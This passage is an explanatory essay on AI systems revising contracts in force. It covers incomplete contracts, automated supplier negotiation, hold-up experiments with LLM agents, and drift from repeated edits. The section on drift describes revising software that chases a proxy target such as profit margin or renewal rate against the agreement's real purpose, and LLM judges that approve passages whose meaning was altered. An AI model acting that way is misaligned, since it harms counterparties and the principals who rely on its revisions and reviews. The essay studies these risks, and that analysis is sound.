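# Risks of letting AI systems revise agreements over time

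## What does it mean to let an AI system revise an agreement?

Software increasingly changes agreements that are already in force. Car insurers reset premiums using driving data, ride-hailing platforms recalculate drivers' pay for a trip, and large retailers use chatbots to renegotiate terms with small suppliers. Revision means any change to the price, terms or policy of an agreement that already binds the parties. A revising system is the software that proposes or makes the change. It can be a simple pricing formula or an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts for a person or firm (its principal), for example by bargaining. Most current AI agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text.

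Letting an AI system revise an agreement raises two main worries. An agreement that software has changed fifty times may no longer do what the parties made it for. And the side with less information or fewer alternatives can lose a little with each change, when no single change is big enough to be worth disputing. Both problems can arise without software, since landlords and banks have always varied their terms. But software makes revision easier, so it can happen far more often, with less human attention to each change.

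### Incomplete contracts

Almost all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they don't cover everything that might happen, and parties have good reasons for signing them. *Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) divides the cost of drafting into thinking (working out what could happen), writing (spelling out each party's duties in each case) and negotiating (bargaining over all of it). There is a further cost after signing, because a term is useless if nobody can observe, or prove to a court, that the event it covers took place.

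When two companies agree to merge, each wants the other to behave sensibly between signing and closing. Nobody can write a full list of permitted actions, because it would need an entry for every event that could occur in those months. The lawyers can write a short closed list, but it will give the wrong result when something unforeseen happens. They can also write an open list and let a court complete it, or use a phrase such as "reasonable efforts" and let a judge decide what it meant. Open lists and broad phrases adapt better to events, but they lead to more litigation and uncertainty.

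Even if AI makes drafting nearly free, consumer contracts may still have plenty of gaps for people or AI systems to fill later. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman doubts the classic prediction that AI will close these gaps. Customers can now use chatbots to attack a clear exclusion clause, so Hoffman guesses that firms may prefer vague grounds for refusing a claim, combined with stricter deadlines and paperwork.

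Software that manages a contract can carry out a term, fill a gap, or change a term. Suppose a food company buys cardboard boxes from a small manufacturer under a three-year contract that requires payment within 30 days. The contract ties the delivery charge to a published diesel price, so software that looks up the price and prints the invoice is carrying out a term. The contract also allows "a reasonable surcharge" on rush orders but gives no figure, so software that sets the surcharge at 6% is filling a gap. Software that moves the payment deadline from 30 days to 60 is changing a term.

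These distinctions are less clear in real clauses. If a contract lets the buyer "adjust prices to reflect market conditions", each new price formally applies the contract rather than changing it, even though the box maker is paid a different amount. A more useful test is whether the parties could have worked out the new figure from what they signed. They could with the diesel formula but not with the adjustment clause, so the adjustment clause carries the risks of revision however a lawyer would classify the change.

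### Self-driving contracts

Casey and Niblett coined the term "self-driving contract" for the most ambitious version of the idea. The parties set only broad objectives when they sign. When the time comes to perform, software turns those objectives into specific terms, using information it has gathered since signing. In the extreme case, the parties agree only on the outcome they want and how to divide the gain, much as a passenger names a destination and leaves the route to the car. Self-driving contracts differ from smart contracts, which enforce fixed terms automatically, without a court or a bank in between. The software in a self-driving contract writes the terms, but a court is still needed to enforce them.

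On Casey and Niblett's account, letting an algorithm revise an agreement barely counts as changing the deal, because on the day of signing the algorithm already contains an answer for every possible state of the world. A party could even test in advance what the software would order in a hypothetical case.

That works for an algorithm that stays the same. Casey and Niblett concede in a footnote that a system that learns may treat similar cases differently over time. They reply that the outcome was still predetermined if the information the system learned from counts as part of the circumstances. This seems true but doesn't much help a box maker who wants to know today what it will earn next year, because the information the system will learn from by then does not exist yet. And if the system's owner retrains the model or swaps it for another, the owner has changed the predetermined outcomes.

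In 2017 Casey and Niblett wrote that no fully self-driving contract existed, only partial forms, chiefly prices that adjust themselves in car insurance, short-term rentals and transport. Their later chapter, *Self-Driving Contracts and AI* (2024), describes contracts in which predictive algorithms, instead of a human referee, fill gaps and update or reform provisions, and says these are "already with us". Self-adjusting prices are easy to find, but the claim that software already reforms other provisions of live contracts is stronger. The closest practice in wide commercial use is probably automated supplier negotiation.

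### Who runs the system, and what it consists of

In the simplest arrangement, one party's system changes the terms under a clause that allows it. Insurance premiums and drivers' pay mostly work this way, and the other party can accept the new terms or leave. Alternatively, each party has its own agent, the two agents bargain, and nothing changes until both accept. In a third arrangement, one shared system revises the terms for both sides, which is the pure form of the self-driving contract.

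Even a shared system, which seems the fairest of these options, needs a supplier. Casey and Niblett regard the choice of supplier as the central problem for the law, and consider a party to the contract, a private third party or the state. They expect arbitration services and insurers to supply such systems, and name Uber and Airbnb as other likely candidates. But a platform that earns a share of each transaction is hardly neutral about its price.

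Under any of these arrangements a revising system has five parts. In the box contract, with the buyer running the system, they might look like this:

- The trigger is whatever starts a revision. Here it is the first day of each month. It could instead be a 5% fall in the price of paper, in which case only the buyer would ever get a review.
- The data are what the system looks at: paper prices, rival quotes, the box maker's delivery record and its answers to earlier offers.
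- The objective is the quantity that the system tries to raise or lower. The buyer's managers may want a reliable supplier at a fair price, but the software needs something it can calculate, and they give it the cost per box.
- The permitted range says which terms can move and how far. Price may move by up to 2% in one revision and the payment deadline may go out to 60 days, while quantity and quality stay fixed.
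- The last part is the rule by which a change takes effect. The box maker has to accept the offer, and then a manager at the buyer signs it off.

On 1 April the system finds two rivals quoting 97 cents, searches for cheaper terms inside its range, and sends the box maker a choice between 98 cents with payment in 30 days and $1.00 with payment in 60. The box maker takes 98 cents. The manager approves, and the new price applies to orders from 1 May.

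Changing any one part can make this a very different arrangement. If the box maker's silence for ten days counted as acceptance, the same software with the same data could cut the price paid to a supplier who was on holiday. The buyer can set out what the system may change, by how much and for what purpose in a document called the system's mandate. In this example, the mandate would cover the objective and the permitted range, but not who can start a revision or how one takes effect.

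### Automated supplier negotiation

Walmart is the best-documented case. It has more than 100,000 suppliers, and *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that about 20% of them had signed standard terms that often nobody negotiated. Hiring buyers to talk to them all would have cost more than it gained. Neglected deals like these are common in large organizations and often renew automatically on unchanged terms, as Raconteur notes. Walmart used a chatbot from the company Pactum to reopen its neglected deals.

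The savings figures that still circulate come from the early pilot. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, repeats a *Harvard Business Review* article's report that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and won an average of 35 extra days to pay. Waiting those extra 35 days costs a supplier that borrows at 8% a year roughly another 0.8% of the invoice.

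Recent accounts describe how much authority the software has better than how much it saves. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), which draws on more than six years of research with large companies, reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used an intermediate approach for maintenance and operations contracts, in which software can adjust prices within set limits and people make the critical decisions. MIT Sloan (2026) named Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. Unilever's AI lab has built an interface to help manage more than $33 billion of yearly spending on materials, but people still make the decisions (Kervin,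 2026, *AI can speed up procurement, but it doesn’t get the final say*).

All of these are very large organizations, and adoption elsewhere looks limited. Simulating a negotiation is much less risky than letting software conduct one, yet only 5% of organizations use generative AI to simulate negotiations and predict their outcomes, and 23% plan to, according to CAPS Research's *CAPS News* (2026).

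The insurance and ride-pricing systems that Casey and Niblett described in 2017 are simpler than LLM agents. They take in data and put out a number. Pactum's system looks like a hybrid, in which a language model does the preparation and fairly conventional rules limit what the system can offer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, write that Walmart has deployed Pactum's "LLM agents", citing Pactum's own website, but Fortune (2021) was already describing Pactum's chatbot negotiations for Walmart more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The most detailed account is an extract from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reprinted by Human Progress. In it, the language models analyze the purchase request, assemble information and identify vendors, but do not write new clauses. A chatbot then sends the vendor perhaps three options, all within parameters that the client has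 set.

The agents in Liang and Xu's experiments are LLMs that choose their own offers and decide when to accept. Liang and Xu left out the approval layers, cost databases and human sign-off that surround commercial systems to see how the models bargain unaided. Their results are evidence about LLMs, but only indirectly about what a Walmart supplier encounters.

### One negotiation or many

In a single negotiation, the parties start with no agreement and stop when they reach one or fail to. Repeated revision has no such end, and each round starts from the last result. The box maker's price is now 98 cents, so the next 2% comes off 98 cents, not the original dollar. If the system takes the full 2% every month for a year, the price ends at about 78 cents (0.98 multiplied by itself twelve times), even though every revision stayed within the permitted range.

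The system also learns from the responses. The box maker chose a lower price over later payment, which showed that it is short of cash. In a one-off deal, the buyer would learn this too late to use it, but here the system can come back in May and offer payment in 15 days for another two cents off.

Revision differs from bargaining because it happens after the parties have agreed. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents, which took 2.98 rounds on average. Those rounds were offers and counteroffers over one contract, and the game ended once the agents agreed. Most experiments on AI bargaining also end at agreement.

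The limited evidence on repeated dealing is mixed. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, which is consistent with learning. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which LLM agents run a simulated business for a year, compared the order of the prices each model got from the same honest supplier for the same item with a random ordering of those prices. For 16 of the 18 models, repeat purchases cost more than they would have in random order, so the agents were, if anything, getting worse deals as the relationship went on. Neither finding measures revision directly, because a repeat purchase is a new deal and not a change to a contract in force. Together, though, they make it unsafe to assume that the party with the AI gains from every extra round.

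The other side's goodwill also matters when the parties will negotiate again. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people played suppliers and a ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. When told to compete, the chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms, and finished faster. When it was told to collaborate, the suppliers trusted it more and were more willing to deal with it again. The competitive chatbot is clearly the better buyer in a single negotiation, but a supplier who expects to face it every month might start looking for another customer.

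## Why leave an agreement open to revision, and what does that cost?

A term that suits both parties when they sign can stop them from trading if conditions later change. The economists Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, measured the value of revision in a laboratory market. Buyers valued a product at 140 points. Making it cost the seller 20 points four times out of five and 80 points otherwise, and neither side knew the cost when they signed. Buyers who signed a fixed price paid about 40, so in sessions without revision, the deal collapsed when the cost was 80, and each side was left with 10 points.

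In other sessions, the buyer could replace the contract once the cost was known. Buyers rescued 80% of the failing deals by raising the price, to 98 points on average. When the cost rose, buyers with fixed prices averaged 31 points instead of 10, and sellers averaged 15.5.

The experiment also gives a reason to keep the first contract simple and revise it when necessary. Some buyers chose a flexible contract, which set a price range at signing and let the buyer pick the price later. When revision was available, buyers with fixed prices earned 85 points on average and buyers with price ranges earned 81.

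Writing out every contingency is also expensive, and cheaper drafting may help less than expected. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, explains a result by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry. Suppose a contract has ten grades of quality. Adding an eleventh requires rules that separate it from each of the other ten, so the total drafting work grows roughly with the square of the number of grades. Each new grade also improves the outcome in fewer cases than the last, so even a tiny drafting cost is enough to make the parties stop before the contract is complete. Rinehart thinks language models could make contracts more complete by cutting this cost, but the economists' result implies that some gaps will remain as long as the cost is above zero.

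Software also makes revision affordable for contracts that were never worth a buyer's time to reopen, such as Walmart's neglected supplier deals.

### Recovering a term and choosing a new one

If a contract has a gap, an LLM may be able to work out from the rest of the text what the parties would have put there. In August 2026 the law professors Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested this on real contracts, starting with three: a booking agreement for a rapper's European tour, an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, and a supply contract between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. They removed a negotiated clause from each, wrote a dispute that the clause would have settled, and asked readers to pick the outcome from four options. They knew what the clause said, so they could mark the answers right or wrong.

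In the bottle dispute, the tea company says it expects to need 110,000 extra bottles, the manufacturer makes them, and the tea company then refuses to take them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for stock it had made because of a forecast.

The 465 lay readers averaged 55%, the 48 lawyers and judges nearly 60%, and six LLMs 88.3%. Guessing would have scored 25%. Arbel and Hoffman then tested the same models on 119 recent commercial contracts, and the models recovered 87% of the hidden clauses.

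Much of this ability comes from knowledge of what contracts usually say. Given only the contract's title, the models still scored 68% on the original three disputes. On the 119 contracts, they were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, and 60% when it reversed that rule. This split is approximate because another model did the sorting. On the bottle dispute, the models did no better than lay readers. Of the 84 runs that answered the main question correctly, none gave the right price when asked what the manufacturer could charge, and most gave the contract price printed prominently at the start. A system that fills gaps this way will serve parties with an ordinary deal well, but it will sometimes give parties with an unusual deal the ordinary term they had bargained to avoid.

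Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a model can revise an agreement well. Every question had a right answer because two parties had already settled the point. Suppose the box buyer from the earlier example wants to move its payment deadline from 30 days to 60. A perfect reader of contracts would report that the deadline is 30 days, but the contract doesn't settle whether 60 would be better, and the two parties will probably disagree about that.

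When a contract is silent on a point, there may be no shared intention to recover, because parties sometimes leave out what they could not agree on. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their results offer little evidence about cases in which the parties disagreed, or would have disagreed had they discussed the point. They suspect that such cases are a minority of live disputes, but call this a guess.

Agreement is also harder to reach when revising a contract than when signing it. When the buyer and the box maker sign, neither knows whether paper will become more expensive or cheaper, so both have some reason to accept a balanced rule. By the time one of them asks for a change, both know who will gain from it. The models in the hidden-term study had no stake in the answer, whereas the buyer's revising system is tasked with lowering the cost per box.

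### Hold-up

Leaving an agreement open can also cause problems before anyone revises it. A party that expects its partner to reopen the price later may not spend money on the relationship now. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, give an example with amounts borrowed from an earlier experiment with people. A supplier can adapt a water treatment unit to fit one aquarium's pipework. This costs the supplier $8,000 and raises the unit's value to the aquarium from $10,000 to $22,000, so together they gain $4,000. But nobody else has any use for the unit, and the supplier cannot get the $8,000 back once it is spent.

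With no contract, the aquarium can wait until the work is done and offer $1,000. The supplier loses $7,000 if it accepts and $8,000 if it refuses, so it accepts. A supplier that expects this does not adapt the unit.

The parties can't agree that the aquarium will pay more for an adapted unit, because in this example no court could verify whether the supplier had adapted it. A fixed price of $15,000 also fails, because the supplier would collect it whether or not it adapted the unit, and would save $8,000 by not adapting it. The aquarium would then pay $15,000 for a unit worth $10,000, so it refuses to sign.

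An option works better. It gives the aquarium the right, but no duty, to buy at $15,000 after seeing what the supplier has done. The aquarium will use that right only if the unit is worth more than $15,000 to it, which means only if the supplier has adapted it. Everything then depends on whether the option is final, or whether the aquarium can decline it and make an offer of its own. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

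| | The option is final | The buyer may decline it and make its own offer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier adapts | Buyer pays 15. Supplier gets 15 − 8 = 7, buyer gets 22 − 15 = 7 | Buyer offers 1. Supplier gets 1 − 8 = −7, buyer gets 22 − 1 = 21 |
| Supplier does not adapt | No sale. Both get 0 | Buyer offers 1. Supplier gets 1, buyer gets 10 − 1 = 9 |

When the option is final, the supplier gets 7 if it adapts and 0 if it doesn't, so it adapts. When the buyer can make its own offer, the supplier gets −7 if it adapts and 1 if it doesn't, so it chooses not to adapt, and the buyer never receives the 21 that makes renegotiation look attractive.

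The buyer still makes 9 under the renegotiable option and only 7 under the final one, so at this price it has no reason to give up its freedom to renegotiate. The supplier bears the loss. But the parties could set the final option's price at 11 instead of 15. The supplier would still adapt and make 3, the buyer would make 11, and both would be better off than under the renegotiable option. In that sense, hold-up wastes money the two could have shared.

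### Why people invest anyway

The risk of hold-up deters less investment than this arithmetic suggests. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) had 960 participants play one-off games for money as sellers and buyers. Without a contract, the seller invested in 41.5% of pairs, although theory predicts that none should. With an option that could not be renegotiated, the seller invested in 90.9% of pairs. A renegotiable option is in theory worth no more than having no contract, but it raised investment to 67.2%.

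Ordinary generosity can explain why some sellers trusted their buyers without a contract, but it doesn't easily explain the rise from 41.5% to 67.2%. The buyer is equally free to set the price in both cases, and a buyer who cares about the seller's earnings should care the same amount in each.

Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the answer may lie in Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). On this account, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to, as well as what it can enforce. A party compares what it receives with the outcomes the contract allowed. If it feels short-changed, it "shades", meaning it keeps to the letter of the deal but performs badly, perhaps by being slow, unhelpful or careless in ways that nobody can take to court. A flexible contract adapts better to events but allows more outcomes, so the parties have more to feel short-changed about.

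The seller's option contract sets a price of 15, so the seller feels entitled to that much and may angrily refuse an offer of 1, even though refusing costs it money. A buyer who expects this pays the 15, or at least makes a decent offer. The seller anticipates that and so invests. The option protects the seller even though nobody can enforce it, as long as buyers believe sellers will take offence at low offers.

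*Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) isolated the effect of having a contract. In the game, a seller agreed to deliver on Wednesday but could ask for a higher price to change the day if another day turned out to suit the buyer better. Other participants bargained with the same money at stake and the same fallback if talks failed, but had never signed a contract. Sellers who had signed one asked for increases 45% smaller than those who had not. Buyers who had signed one were also more likely to reject an increase of a given size.

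In the revision experiment by Fehr and colleagues, a few buyers ignored these feelings and used their power to replace the contract simply to cut the price, with no change in costs to justify it. The seller could not block the cut, but could pay 5 points to deliver low quality, which cost the buyer 40 points. Sellers did so in more than half of these cases, compared with about 5% when the buyer left a fixed price alone. A typical fixed price was about 38 and buyers could not go below 35, so a cut saved the buyer three or four points, but the resulting drop in quality cost the buyer about 19 on average. Larger possible savings would make the cut more tempting, and Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that the temptation in their experiment was low.

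Economists agree more about the existence of reference points than about how they work. Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, reran the original test of the theory and again found that contracts affected what people felt entitled to, but the pattern of shading was substantially different. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008) had run the original test in *Contracts as Reference Points*, and their results suggested that competition before signing makes terms seem legitimate. Bartling and Schmidt, however, found no sign that competition strengthened the effect. If entitlement comes from competition or real bargaining, small suppliers may feel less attached to standard terms they signed without negotiating, and a buyer that revises those terms may meet less resistance.

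### The same game between AI agents

In October 2026 Yao and colleagues published a version of Hoppe and Schmitz's game with AI agents in both roles. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each had instructions to maximize their principal's profit. They played 96 business scenarios under each contract. Each model played as seller against the other, and GPT also played against itself. The table gives the share of all pairs in which both parties took part and the seller invested.

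| Contract | People (Hoppe and Schmitz) | AI agents (Yao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |
| Final option | 90.9% | 100% |

The agents behaved as the theory predicts. The final option worked slightly better for them than for people, and the renegotiable option, which one Claude seller said "doesn't bind", gave no protection. Under the fixed price, every buyer agent refused to sign.

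Because the sellers did not invest, the games could not show how a buyer would have treated a seller who did. Yao and colleagues therefore separately told buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit. On the original scale, new buyer agents offered at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. Seller agents who were told that they had adapted the unit and faced a low offer accepted it in all 768 trials, whether or not a contract had named a price of $15,000. Among people, the renegotiable option probably works because sellers might refuse a low offer and buyers fear that they will, but these seller agents never refused and the buyer agents did not act as if they might.

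The one partial exception was that a Claude buyer sometimes offered enough to cover the seller's $8,000 when it continued its own earlier conversation instead of starting afresh. It did so in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. The average offer was still far too low to make investing worthwhile, and the contract didn't help.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the instruction to maximize profit produced the result by removing it, and nothing changed. In other variants, they described the deal in plain business language without payoff formulas, dropped the sentence saying that the parties would never meet again, stopped asking for written reasons, and had the agents act through software tools. They also tested a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across the main games and all these variants, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to invest without a final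 option. Two did, and both lost money.

In further games, the researchers priced the final option so that investing would lose money, for example by setting the price below the cost of the work. Of the 185 sellers who faced such a decision, 184 declined to invest, so the agents were not just following a rule that final options are good and renegotiable ones are bad.

The result reversed when the seller set the price. With no contract, a seller that had adapted the unit could charge 21 or 22 for it and keep 13 or 14 after costs, while an unadapted unit would fetch at most 10. Every seller adapted. With the renegotiable option added, no seller did. The option capped the price of an adapted unit by letting the buyer take it at 15, which would leave the seller with 7 after costs. The seller did better to skip the work and sell an unadapted unit, whose price was not capped, for 9 or 10. Whether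 such a contract helps or harms can therefore depend on who can make the next offer.

The gap between 67.2% and 0% does not measure the effect of replacing people with AI, because the human and agent figures come from separate studies, 15 years apart, with different incentives and instructions. The 96 scenarios are also variations on one game, and the models played it almost identically each time. The result therefore held when the game was reworded, but the zeros should not be counted as hundreds of independent tests.

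The games were also one-shot. Removing the sentence that said so still left the seller with no later chance to refuse an order or warn other suppliers. Sellers in real supply contracts usually have that chance, and Yao and colleagues say renegotiable contracts could become useful again when dealings are repeated and reputation matters.

Finally, renegotiation consisted of one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with no discussion. That gives the party making the offer unusual power, but milder bargaining would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that, with no contract, the two sides always split the value of the unit equally. An adapted unit brings the seller 11, or 3 after the cost of the work, while a plain one brings 5, so the seller still does not invest. Adapting would pay only if the seller received more than two-thirds of the value.

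Most automated supplier negotiation today is between software and a person, which neither experiment covers. A human supplier can take offence at an insulting offer and refuse it, and a buyer's agent that does not expect this may make the offer anyway, so that both sides lose the deal. If both sides use agents like those in the October study, it would be unwise to count on a sense of fairness to protect a term that the buyer is free to ignore.

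### When renegotiation does no harm

Hold-up can occur only when one party has to invest money first, the investment is worth little outside the relationship, and the other party can capture the benefit by reopening the price. A box maker that buys an ordinary cutting machine faces little risk, because it can use the machine for any customer.

Renegotiation also does less harm when the investment lowers the investor's own costs. Suppose the box maker has a firm order at a price of 15 and spends 8 on making the boxes, for a profit of 7. Spending 3 on better equipment would cut the production cost to 2 and raise its profit to 10. If the buyer later asks for a lower price, the box maker can insist on the order as signed and still make 10, so its investment is safe.

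Now suppose the box maker spends the money on making the boxes more useful to the buyer. Insisting on the order brings in 15 whether or not it made the improvement, so the right to insist doesn't reward the extra work. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call investments that benefit the other party "cooperative" and those that benefit the investor "selfish". Contracts can support selfish investments even if the parties may renegotiate, but for cooperative investments, a contract that the parties cannot protect from renegotiation may be no better than none.

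The protection for selfish investments depends on the supplier's right to refuse a revision. Many AI systems that now revise agreements work under clauses that let one party change the price alone. Under such a clause, the box maker can't insist on the old price. If the buyer's system also collects data on suppliers' costs, it can detect the saving and cut the price to match, so even an investment in the box maker's own efficiency is open to hold-up.

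Repeated dealing can help, though the theory does not favor one kind of contract. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, models a buyer and seller who trade repeatedly, with the seller investing each time. The paper shows that a simple fixed-price contract can support higher investment, even where it would be worthless in a single deal, because the parties combine it with an informal understanding backed by future trade. In other cases they do better with the informal understanding alone.

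Revision is easiest to defend when it rescues a failing deal, as Fehr and colleagues' experiment showed when production costs rose. Even these revisions left some resentment, and sellers delivered low quality after 15% of them, although the buyer had raised the price. That was about the same rate as under contracts with a built-in price range, and far below the rate after a price cut made purely for gain.

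The remaining way to prevent hold-up is to make the important term final, but this is hard to do. If the aquarium lets its option lapse, the adapted unit is still worth $22,000 to it and nothing to anyone else. Both sides would then gain from a new bargain, so they would have to turn down money to keep their promise not to renegotiate. In the experiments, the rules of the game prevented renegotiation. Yao and colleagues did not test whether firms can bind their agents in the same way, for instance with limits on revision that neither agent can lift.

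A contract can leave some terms open to revision and fix others. A buyer that wants its box maker to pay for special tooling could leave delivery charges and order sizes open to monthly revision, but fix the price of the boxes made with that tooling until the box maker has recovered the cost of the tooling. The buyer would then need to bar its software from renegotiating that price or offering a new contract in place of the old one.

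## How can an agreement drift from what the parties meant?

Even if a buyer fixes the price of its specially tooled boxes, software can keep revising the other terms. Each revision may be valid, and the agreement can still produce a result that neither side wanted. Drift is a growing gap between the revised agreement and its original intent, which is what the parties meant it to achieve when they made it, as far as the text and circumstances show. Software can cause drift by pursuing the wrong target, carrying its own mistakes into later revisions, giving a word a new meaning, or treating a promise as a setting it can change. A safeguard against one of these causes may not prevent the others.

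### Pursuing the wrong number

A small hotel pays a heating company to look after its boiler, with four inspections a year. The company's software can propose changes to the schedule and the fee, and its objective is to increase the company's profit margin. Records show that hotels rarely complain about a missed summer inspection, so the software offers to cut the inspections to two a year and take $200 off the fee. The hotel accepts.

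Suppose the company saves $600 by skipping two visits and charges the hotel $200 less, so its profit rises by $400. Suppose also that the chance of a winter breakdown rises from 2% to 10%, and that a breakdown costs the hotel $15,000. The hotel saves $200 but takes on an extra expected loss of $1,200. Together the two parties are $600 worse off, even though the company's margin has improved and nobody has broken the contract.

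The hotel signed because it wanted reliable heating in January. Neither side wrote this down, since it seemed obvious. The company can also calculate its margin every day, but it learns about reliability only after a bad winter. Giving the software a target other than margin may just create a similar problem. Software that aimed for a high renewal rate might propose moving the renewal date from June to December, when the hotel wouldn't risk changing companies.

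The objective that a firm gives its software is a kind of incomplete contract. It leaves out most of what the firm cares about, for the same reasons that ordinary contracts have gaps. When people work under an incomplete contract, courts can supply implied terms, and custom and common sense cover much of the rest. A heating engineer knows without reading the contract that the guests should be warm. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has to find a way to give software the same help in filling gaps.

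LLMs already know much of what they need to infer an agreement's purpose. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's study could usually work out what a missing clause had contained, so an LLM agent could probably tell that a boiler contract is meant to provide heat. But it might not act on that knowledge. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit, their agents behaved exactly as before, so deleting a crude target may not be enough to make an agent pursue the contract's purpose.

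Repeated revision makes a poor target more harmful. The first cuts may be real savings if, say, the hotel never needed an inspection in July. Once the easy savings are gone, the software can raise the margin only by cutting things the hotel needs. Good results from the first few revisions are therefore weak evidence that the next few will also go well.

### Copying errors forward

A furniture maker's contract lets its supplier substitute another fabric "only with the buyer's prior written consent". Every month, an LLM agent updates the prices and tidies the wording. By the fourth version the supplier can substitute fabric "after notifying the buyer", and by the ninth, "where necessary". Each version resembles the one before, so a manager who compares only the latest two will probably approve them all. The buyer in the box contract at least intended each 2% price cut, whereas nobody here decided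 to give up the buyer's veto.

DELEGATE-52, a test that Microsoft researchers released in April 2026, measures how much LLMs damage a document over many edits. It covers 19 models and 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. A model receives an editing instruction and then, in a fresh session, an instruction that reverses it. For example, it might split an expense ledger by category and then merge the entries again. A perfect editor would return the original document, so any difference in content is damage. After ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, the best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

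If a model kept the same share of the remaining content in each of 20 interactions and ended with 75% of the original, it would lose about 1.4% per interaction (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75). That seems similar to the slow erosion of the fabric clause.

The models made many round trips almost perfectly, then lost a large part of the document in a single one. Round trips that lost at least 10 percentage points accounted for more than 80% of the total damage. By the end, 38% of Gemini runs, 50% of Claude runs and 55% of GPT runs had at least one such failure.

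A firm would do better to check every version of an agreement for a large error than to expect 1.4% damage from each revision, tolerate small errors and check only every tenth version. A short trial could also mislead the firm, because only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a serious failure in the first round trip. The strongest models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, and corruption may be harder to notice than a missing clause because a wrong figure in the right place looks normal.

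How much of this applies to a contract depends on what the software edits. GPT 5.4 preserved about 20 percentage points more of the content when it repeated one kind of edit than when it rotated among five to ten. It preserved 91% of the content in documents about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, but only 60% at 10,000 tokens. Models also handled repetitive, structured files better than ordinary prose. An agent that redrafts a long supply agreement in a different way each month is therefore close to the worst case. A system that only changes a price in a database avoids this problem because it never rewrites the contract.

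Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the damage done by strong models at 19–34% and describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. Microsoft says commercial systems can reduce the errors with verification and specialized tools, but gives no figures for the reduction. Basic tools for running code and handling files did not help in the test itself.

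The scores are also dated. GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on this test over the previous 16 months. Today's models probably do less damage, but the pattern may be the same. The better models in the test had fewer serious failures and had them later, but were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

### Checking a rewritten contract

A second AI model could check each revision before it takes effect, but the model may miss a changed word if the surrounding text has changed too.

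Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 short passages, such as "some" to "all" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four models then judged whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original, which it never did. In the first version, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, a model had also reworded the other sentences, but the altered sentence was the same as in the first. The third used the same text as the second and gave the judges a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and similar points. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the passage.

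| Judge | Planted change only | Rest of passage also reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case, DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek noticed the same change but called it minor and approved the passage.

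The rewording seems to have changed other meanings too, since a review of 24 reworded passages found a possible further change in 20. Those changes should have made the judges more likely to reject the passages. However, the passages were not contracts, and the judges were small or inexpensive models, so the leading models may do better. Kaliutau also did not measure how often the checklist would reject a faithful rewrite. A simpler precaution for a contract is to forbid the agent to reword any clause it has no reason to change, which would have kept the fabric clause unchanged through every price update.

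An agreement can also drift when an AI system leaves the other clauses alone, because one change sometimes requires another. Suppose the box buyer moves its payment deadline from 30 days to 60, but a separate clause still charges interest on invoices more than 45 days old. A buyer that pays on day 50 is now on time but still owes interest. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether LLM editors make such follow-up changes in scientific manuscripts. Even the strongest system missed roughly 30% of the hard cases, in which the later text depends on the altered fact without simply repeating it.

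Errors can also come from working on an old copy. The buyer's agent may revise a version priced at 98 cents after the parties have agreed on 96. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that ties each set of permitted edits to one fixed version of a document and saves only the exact result shown in a preview. They deliberately introduced faults in tests on technical documents, and none got through in 144 trials. The system keeps track of versions, but Chen and colleagues do not claim it proves that an edit has the right meaning. An edit that replaced "consent" with "notice" would still pass if nobody objected to the preview.

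### Two agents, one word

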